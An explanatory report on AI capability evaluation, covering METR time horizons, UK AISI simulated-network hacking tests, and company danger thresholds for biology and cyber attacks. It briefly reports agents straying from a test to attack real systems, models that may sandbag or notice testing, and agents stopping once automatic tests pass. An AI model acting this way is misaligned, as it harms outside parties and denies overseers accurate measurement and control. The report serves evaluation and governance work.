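METR tested the effect of automatic scoring more directly in August 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, then graded the results with the projects' own tests and by having a person judge whether the code was ready to use. About 38% of the attempts passed the tests. None was ready to use, mostly because the agent had left out tests or documentation or had written code below the project's standards. The same work therefore gives a respectable 50% horizon when scored by the tests but no horizon when scored by a person, because an agent that never succeeds has no 50% horizon.

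In a March 2026 follow-up, maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. They would have rejected about half. The fixes came from 2024 and 2025 models, and later models may do better. The agents may have been unable to meet the maintainers' standards, or they may have been able to but stopped once the tests passed. A pass rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

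Horizons also depend on whose time METR counts. The professionals it uses are new to each project, as a new employee would be. On a small set of METR's own software tasks, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 40 hours would take an insider only two to eight. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. The gap between contractors and insiders could explain much of the difference between that result and November's horizon of a working week.

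Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such company data that the forecasts are badly inflated. Naam finds that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times Google's internal figure and 41 times OpenAI's. If familiarity accounts for a factor of five to 18, part of that gap remains, most likely because real work is untidy.

Time horizons also vary by field. The UK AI Security Institute estimates separate horizons for hacking tasks, and *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's idea to unusual machine-learning problems, puts Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, three times METR's figure. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so no single number can be used to predict success on an unfamiliar kind of large task.

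In November 2026 METR added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff graded the designs. A year earlier every model had scored "clearly below the bar". This time Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", but the staff found none of the designs good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR has too few such tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

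In the first half of 2025, METR tested whether AI saves programmers time in practice, which a time horizon does not measure. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. The developers expected the tools to save 24% of their time. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models they used, had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tests.

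Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with newer tools and more developers. In February 2026 it reported that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR considered both figures unreliable and thought they probably underestimated the speedup. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, so some stayed out of the trial. Others didn't submit the tasks they expected AI to help with most, because METR might have assigned them to do those tasks without it.

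## The UK's simulated company networks

METR builds its horizons from many separate tasks, and forecasters then apply them to far larger projects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release, measures hacking ability on tasks of three sizes. It has often run the same model on more than one size, so its results allow a fairly direct check of whether success on small tasks predicted success on large ones.

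The smallest tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Each tests specific skills in isolation. AISI grades the puzzles at four levels, and no model could complete one at the expert level before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level puzzles, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

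The next larger test is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to work through on its own. According to AISI, experts plant a chain of weaknesses in the network, and the attacker starts with access to it. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to complete control of it, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

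The largest test is Zero Energy, a company network with much stronger protection and no planted way in.

### Results on The Last Ones

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study by AISI, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens per run, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in three of its ten runs. A later version of the same model finished in six of ten.

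OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished three runs of ten, although it solved the single-skill tasks almost every time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, describes six such tasks that would take a human expert about eight to 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens, and it always solved the sixth when AISI removed that limit. The whole network takes an expert less than twice as long as the longest of these tasks, so length alone is a weak explanation for the drop from near-certain success to 30%. The network also requires the model to combine different skills across many machines and recover when something fails, which the single tasks hardly test.

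### From average steps to finished attacks

How often an AI that averages 22 of 32 steps should finish the attack depends on how the difficulty is spread over the steps. The calculation below uses AISI's averages but is not AISI's own.

Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that a model passes each one with probability p regardless of the others, and that a run ends at the first failure. The average number of steps completed is then p + p² + p³ and so on up to p³², and the chance of finishing is p³². Solving for p gives:

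| Model | Average steps | Implied chance per step | Implied share of complete runs | Actual complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Both models finished less often than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that the steps are not equally hard. The best run in AISI's study of seven models completed 22 steps, equivalent to about six of the 14 hours the study estimated a human expert would need. (The 20-hour estimate came later.) An expert would therefore average about 16 minutes on each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes on each of the last ten.

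A bottleneck, meaning a step that stops many runs, can make the average number of steps completed almost useless for predicting how many runs finish. If step 17 were impossible and all the earlier steps were easy, every run would end after 16 steps and none would finish. If instead the first step stopped half the runs and the rest were easy, the average would still be 16 of the 32 steps, but half the runs would finish. The April results for Mythos Preview look a little more like the first pattern. Its three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 completed steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each. Under the equal-difficulty formula, they would have averaged fewer than 14.

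Cooling Tower shows how an early bottleneck can hide a model's ability on later steps. It has seven steps, less than a quarter as many as The Last Ones, yet the most recent models in AISI's study completed only 1.2 to 1.4 of them on average and never got past three. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, which came later. The newer checkpoint completed the whole range in three of ten runs.

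Ten runs per model are too few to settle whether bottlenecks explain the shortfall on The Last Ones. A model with a 46% chance of finishing each run would finish three or fewer out of ten about a quarter of the time, and a model with a 22% chance would finish none about 9% of the time. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%. The improvement from three to six is also uncertain, since two sets of ten runs by a model with a constant 45% chance of finishing each run would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement.

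It would take about 70 runs to tell a true rate of 30% from one of 46% with reasonable confidence. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. At that price, 70 runs would cost about $6,000, which is not much for a government deciding how to respond to a new model.

### How the computing budget changes the result

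Models also completed more steps when testers let them use more tokens. In AISI's study, each tenfold increase in the token limit added roughly the same number of steps, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the average number of steps by up to 59%. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this improvement.

Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps when its budget rose tenfold, from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The eighteen months of development between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 added about eight steps at the smaller budget. A tester who capped the budget at 10 million tokens would therefore have greatly underestimated what an attacker could do by spending more. According to The Decoder, a run of 100 million tokens cost only about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models whose weights anyone can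 download.

The token budget also matters for AISI's version of the time horizon, which resembles METR's but covers hacking. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its single-skill tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. At 80% success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. For these horizons, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on the networks. It does so because the newest models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

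This keeps the scale usable but understates what models can do. It probably understates their growth too, since AISI says that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. In a later post, AISI reported that raising the limits changed both the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve and how fast the best models appeared to improve. A hacking horizon of 16 minutes therefore describes a model working within a particular budget, and a government that read it as the model's limit would be wrong by an unknown amount.

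### The doubling time that kept falling

In November 2025, AISI estimated that hacking horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even the 4.7-month trend. In May, AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the beginning of a new, faster trend.

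AISI had warned that its curve was not a prediction. It had also checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and found that the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check can show whether one unusual model has distorted the trend, but not whether later models will follow it, and the next two did not.

The tasks had begun to limit what could be measured, as METR's had. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even within the 2.5-million-token limit, so the tasks could not show whether its horizon was slightly or far above 12 hours.

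### Zero Energy

AISI had said in April that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because its simulated networks lacked protections that real ones often have. The Zero Energy network was meant to answer part of that question, and took five months to design, build and secure. The American security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed its design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, with automated protection on the machines. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and gave them no further guidance.

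The technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and a fault in AISI's equipment cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so the result does not establish perfect reliability, but no result in the earlier sequence came close to it.

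*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five-hour run in the title was the fastest. A larger token budget does not explain the success, because the median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than AISI had allowed Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones.

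AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But models solved it the first time AISI used it.

Someone who knew only GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier results might have expected it to solve Zero Energy at least occasionally. It had come close to completing The Last Ones, and it had done well on smaller tasks. Before AISI published its results, the security company Irregular had compared it with the newer GPT-6 Astra. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol's average success was 94% on small network-attack tasks and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-6 Astra's was 100% on both.

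Some of the difference arises because small failure rates compound over many steps. If a model passed each step of a 32-step attack 94% of the time, it would finish only about 14% of its runs, so a six-point gap on small tasks can produce a much larger gap on a long attack. But that calculation assumes a known route, and Zero Energy had none. The Astra models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar parts of the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had never seen a model do this in its ranges. The single-skill scores hardly measure that ability, since each puzzle already contains a weakness for the model to find. GPT-5.6 Sol may have lacked that ability or fallen short in some other way. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

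Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", but the model took over AISI's hardened network every time it completed a run. The two organisations probably meant different things by "hardened", and they used different set-ups. Either result alone would have been a poor basis for judging whether the model could break into a well-protected company.

### What the networks leave out

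AISI misconfigured Zero Energy, giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended, though they still had no login credentials. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise". The models began with access that a real intruder would first have to gain. The Last Ones also starts with the attacker already inside, so AISI's networks have mostly tested the middle of an attack. A model that rarely gets in would have little chance of completing a whole attack, however well it does afterwards. The next version of Zero Energy will test starts outside and inside the network separately.

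The network also had no security team watching for intruders and responding to them, so an attacker lost only time when an attempt failed. With defenders, each hour inside the network would carry a risk of being caught. If, for illustration, a security team had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder in any given hour, GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run of 15.4 hours would go unnoticed about 20% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra's run of 42.6 hours about 1% of the time. Two models with perfect records on the undefended network could therefore differ greatly on a defended one. Irregular's figures also suggest that skill at avoiding detection may not improve along with other skills. On its small evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although one of them always solved Zero Energy and the other never did.

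The overall effect of other differences from real companies is harder to judge. The simulated network is small and has no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems, so an intruder has fewer openings but also less to navigate. Its software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had to switch off one Windows protection that did not work in the simulation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists these limits but also notes that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might improve the results. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

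AISI also switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking. The results therefore measure what the models can do when told to attack without restraint, which is the right measure for OpenAI's own rating of both models' hacking ability as "Critical", its highest level. They do not show how much a member of the public could achieve with the same models, or whether a model would keep to its assigned task. In July 2026, some agents strayed from their task and attacked real targets during another of AISI's hacking tests (described in AISI's *Incident Report*).

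Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* points out that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, which makes his inference more modest than it may seem. Success on a well-protected network is decent evidence that an AI could break into similar but badly protected ones, provided that nobody is watching them closely.

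Haigh also expects models with downloadable weights to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, because they have trailed the best closed models by four to six months on AISI's tests. The gap on The Last Ones was about seven months, which gives much the same date. However, AISI measured these gaps before Zero Energy existed, and it cautioned at the time that they did not predict whether downloadable models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

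## Company danger thresholds for biology and hacking

OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two Astra models is based on a threshold the company set in advance to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Other AI companies have set similar thresholds for hacking and for help with biological weapons. These thresholds would be easy to apply if a company could measure how far each new model is from the danger level and calculate when a later one would reach it, as physicists did with the first nuclear reactor.

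### A threshold that could be computed

In late 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago was stacking graphite and uranium in layers to build a reactor, which they called a pile. A neutron that splits a uranium nucleus releases more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. One starting neutron leads to k neutrons, then k², then k³. As long as k is below 1, the total is finite:

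1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

At k = 1 the reaction sustains itself. The team wanted to predict which layer would bring the pile to that point. They could not measure k directly, but they could count neutrons inside the pile, and the count is proportional to the multiplication, 1 ÷ (1 − k).

| k | Multiplication, 1 ÷ (1 − k) | Inverse, 1 − k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
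| 0.98 | 50 | 0.02 |

The neutron count alone gives a poor sense of how close the pile is to a self-sustaining reaction. It doubles as k goes from 0.90 to 0.95, grows 2.5-fold by 0.98, and rises without limit as k approaches 1. Its inverse falls in a straight line to zero. If k rose by the same amount with every layer, and these three readings came at layers 40, 45 and 48, a line through their inverses would reach zero at layer 50. In the real pile k rose unevenly, so the team corrected the readings for the pile's size before plotting them. From the plot they expected the reaction to sustain itself at about the 57th layer, and it first did so on 2 December, with 57 layers in place.

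Fermi could do this because physicists had a theory of what happens at k = 1, and the neutron count measured the quantity the theory described. The pile also followed the same rules at layer 56 as at layer 20. The theory also gave the safety margin above k = 1. A little under 1% of the neutrons come out seconds late, so just above k = 1 the reaction grows slowly enough for people to stop it with control rods.

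AI developers' closest equivalent to a neutron count is the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow, but no theory predicts the loss at which a model could guide somebody through making a pathogen. The way models gain abilities can also change, as it did when developers began training them to reason at length before answering. Companies therefore test directly for dangerous abilities and try to do so early.

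### How a frontier safety framework works

Companies set out these tests in frontier safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards required once a model has a given dangerous ability. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve had done so by December 2025. Of those twelve frameworks, nine included capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven had a plan for bringing out a model's full abilities in tests.

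The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and explain how they set and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice asks companies to define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached.

The companies define their thresholds differently. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, set one at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking covers a model that can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. OpenAI (2026) repeats this wording in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*.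 Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its hacking threshold at "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale".

OpenAI's threshold is about what a model can do by itself, which testers can at least try out on a well-protected system. Anthropic's is about what people can do with the model's help, so testing it requires human participants or a good substitute for them. Google's requires estimates of how much harm attackers would do without AI and how much more they would do with it, and no test of a model can provide either estimate.

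OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at its "High" level. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model, because a model that can attack hardened systems could do damage from inside the laboratory.

Google's testers set an "alert threshold" below the danger threshold, to warn that a model may reach the danger threshold before the next full assessment. When a model sets off the alert, staff judge how close it is to the danger threshold. They may then apply safeguards or, if they think the model is still far away, raise the alert threshold. The alert serves the same purpose as Fermi's plot, except that staff have to choose the distance between the two thresholds by judgement.

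### Biology and Claude Opus 4

Before May 2025, Anthropic had released all its models under a basic set of protections called ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model that was far enough below every threshold for ASL-2 to be appropriate, or one that had passed a threshold if the stricter ASL-3 safeguards were already in place. To meet the first condition, Anthropic had to show that the model was well below every threshold, and a lack of evidence that it had passed one was not enough.

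Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, though it had not determined whether the model had done so. It released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content, and tighter security to prevent theft of the model.

Anthropic's test report for the model, called a system card, describes a trial that came close to testing the question in the policy. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet sources, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Outside graders scored the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group using Opus 4 averaged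 63%.

Anthropic turned these scores into an "uplift", the score with the model divided by the score without it. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 and Sonnet 4's was 1.70. Anthropic estimated from its own modelling that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the added risk acceptable and that an uplift of five would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower limit, but too close to it for Anthropic to rely on the difference. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

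That caution was reasonable, because the ratio depends heavily on the weaker group's score. If the internet group had averaged 20%, the same 63% would have given an uplift of 3.15, above the lower limit. An average of 30% would have given 2.1. A few participants having a good or bad day could shift the average by that much.

The trial also graded written plans. The score could overstate the danger, because someone who writes a better plan may still fail in the laboratory, where hands-on skill matters. It could also understate the danger, because a real group would have months instead of two days and could ask the model for help whenever an experiment went wrong. Nobody has measured the size of either error, so the trial could support "cannot rule out" much better than it could support a yes or a no.

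### Hacking and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's models quickly improved their hacking scores before the company reached the same position. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said then it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

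On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, based on experts' assessments and test results from the previous few days. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, and continued the work that did.

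OpenAI was already slowing down for another reason. In July, during a hacking test, its agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but the incident led to a two-week pause in some training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

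Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating. A model earns this rating if it can either attack hardened targets given only a general goal, or find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some answers had been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and gained full control of a hardened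 operating system starting from an ordinary user's account.

Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, was more reserved, concluding that fully hardened targets were beyond Astra. It used FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group, Elite.

That conclusion is weak evidence of a ceiling, because Irregular's difficulty levels are predictions, and they matched the results poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. If Hard challenges are no harder for a model than Medium ones, the "Elite" label is a poor guide to how far the model is from solving Elite challenges. Astra's later success on Zero Energy also suggests that Irregular's tests had not reached the limit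 of Astra's abilities.

The two assessments also differed on what counted as a hardened target. Irregular switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer, and noted that the attack Astra found would not by itself take over a normal browser. OpenAI's experts left a sandbox in place, and Astra got out of it. The rule requires "many" hardened systems but doesn't define how many, or how well protected they must be. OpenAI published two main examples. The rating therefore depended on a judgement about the rule's wording as well as on measurements of the model, though the later results make that judgement look sound.

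Few people had expected a model to reach this level soon. One commenter on *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the April 2025 version, wrote that the Critical threshold for hacking "sounds extremely high". The December 2023 version required working attacks "across all software projects", while the 2025 version requires them only against many hardened systems. Nobody would claim that Astra can break all software, so it probably would not have met the older condition.

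Astra reached the danger threshold, and OpenAI released it after adding safeguards, which it also had to test. On a set of requests designed to get around the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker's attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59%. For this reason OpenAI did not rely on refusals alone, and an attacker would still have to get past monitoring and account checks.

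OpenAI worried about Astra's own conduct as well as its users'. It wrote that even with no malicious user, a model this good at hacking could cause harm if it took unauthorised actions. The Critical threshold measures only ability, so the rating doesn't indicate how likely this is.

The ability also spread quickly to cheaper models. By late October OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also rates Critical, at $1 per million input tokens, half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI gives reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software as a typical job for the model, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). It has held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until that model meets its safety standards.

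### Why the line is hard to place

Companies can't directly test whether a model would help cause a catastrophe, because they would have to give it to people who want to cause one and see whether they succeed. They instead use substitutes, such as having the model write a plan for a weapon or attack a simulated company, and have to guess how the results relate to real harm. That guess also depends on things outside the model. Google's framework, for example, treats the added risk from releasing a model as low if equally capable models with few safeguards are already available to the public. The risk from releasing a model could therefore go from unacceptable to acceptable within a month, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

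A test also shows only the abilities that testers managed to draw out of the model. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, because testers had either not let the model write out its reasoning or not taken the best of several answers (Anthropic 2026). The company thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. Google acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than it puts into assessing them, and says its tests have to be conservative for that reason.

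Models may also notice that they are being tested, or perform below their real ability.

To cover the time between tests, the first version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety buffer, so that a model which passed its tests would still be below the danger threshold after a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 Anthropic reported that its methods could not predict this confidently, and that it had relied on rough predictions in one area. It considered this a small risk while abilities improved smoothly with scale. Fermi's team made the equivalent prediction with a ruler and two or three data points. When abilities jump, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on Zero Energy, a buffer based on the last few models gives little protection.

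There may be no single danger threshold for a given harm. Google defines its thresholds as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published by MIRI, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object that several abilities might each be enough. A model could help someone engineer a pathogen because it has an expert's practical knowledge of biology, because it can learn any skill it needs, or because it is very good at planning and delegating. Tests of biological knowledge would catch the first kind of model but could miss the other two.

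### Whether anything could serve as an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether people would recognise such a warning in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that people look to others to decide whether they are in danger, and that a fire alarm matters because it lets everybody know that everybody else knows about the fire, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

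He argued that nothing short of AGI itself would do this for AGI. Each new result would impress some people while others pointed out what the system still could not do, and leading researchers would remain unsure until very late. One of his examples was Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

Fermi's story only partly supports the argument. He was wrong in 1939, before physicists had made the necessary measurements, but by late 1942 he could predict almost to the layer when the reaction would start. An alarm became possible once physicists knew what to measure. It is unclear whether AI developers will have such a measure before they need it. So far they have relied on tests of particular abilities.

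The companies can point to Opus 4 and Astra as cases where those tests worked. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stricter safeguards because they could not rule out the danger, without waiting for an attack to prove it. OpenAI says it wrote its framework in 2023, well before any model approached these levels, to decide in advance what it would do. These precautions address the worry that nobody would act until everyone was certain.

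Both companies found out late, however. OpenAI's tests raised the question of whether Astra was Critical when staff were already using it, whereas Fermi's team had its answer before laying the last layer. The warning also went to one company at a time. When OpenAI paused some training in August, other developers had no obligation to do the same, and in the smoke-filled room experiment people stay seated because the others do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

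In an essay, Collman and colleagues reviewed five company frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. They say the companies treat a test result as the model's real ability and don't allow for false negatives, where a dangerous model passes the test. None of the frameworks required the company to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, as NASA does for its missions.

An example with invented numbers shows why false negatives matter. Suppose that one new model in five has some dangerous ability, and that the tests miss it one time in ten but never raise a false alarm. Out of 100 models, 20 have the ability, and the tests clear two of them along with the 80 harmless ones, so about 2.4% of the cleared models are dangerous. If a company clears ten such models and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 22%. Collman and colleagues point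 out that no company had published its own figures for these inputs.

They give Anthropic credit for testing for early signs of an ability instead of waiting for the ability itself, which leaves some margin for error. They also think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence, but that claim goes well beyond what the gaps in the frameworks can prove. Their complaint about missing numbers does not depend on that claim, and Anthropic has since responded to part of the complaint.

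### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's next threshold for AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming steadily harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite.

Under the old policy, if a model needed safeguards that Anthropic could not provide, the company would pause development until it could. The new policy drops that promise and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, lists the main commitments of the first kind. Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds.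 When a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research, the company will pursue goals that it publishes in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes as "ambitious but achievable".

Every three to six months, the company also began publishing Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its released models. Outside experts review some of them. This is close to what Collman and colleagues had asked for, though a company estimating its own risk has an interest in a low figure.

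According to the news summary *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*, Anthropic gave two main reasons. It had become less certain that it could measure whether a model was past a threshold, especially in biology, and some safeguards would work only if governments or several countries coordinated them. The Opus 4 trial had already shown the first difficulty. A promise to stop at a threshold is hard to keep or enforce when no one can tell whether a model has passed it. The second reason concerns competition, since a company that pauses alone may only lose its place to a less careful one. Critics can reply that this gives every company the same excuse, and that Anthropic weakened its promise just as its models were approaching the thresholds.

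The new thresholds were also hard to state precisely. Version 3.0 set the AI research threshold at the point where AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers asked whether this meant AI systems would improve twice as fast or researchers would be twice as productive. In April, version 3.1 specified the first meaning and added that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. In May, version 3.3 reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

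### A proposed measure for common limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure closer to Fermi's k. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text before any further training, and whose logarithm is the loss. He wants companies to agree on limits based partly on perplexity and not to cross them until they have better ways of understanding and monitoring their models.

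Pachocki bases the idea on OpenAI's experience with mathematics. The company had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He expects further large changes at around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

The main difference from the reactor is that physicists knew what would happen at k = 1 before anyone had built a pile that reached it, whereas the meaning of 0.76 became clear only afterwards. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's reply that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale.

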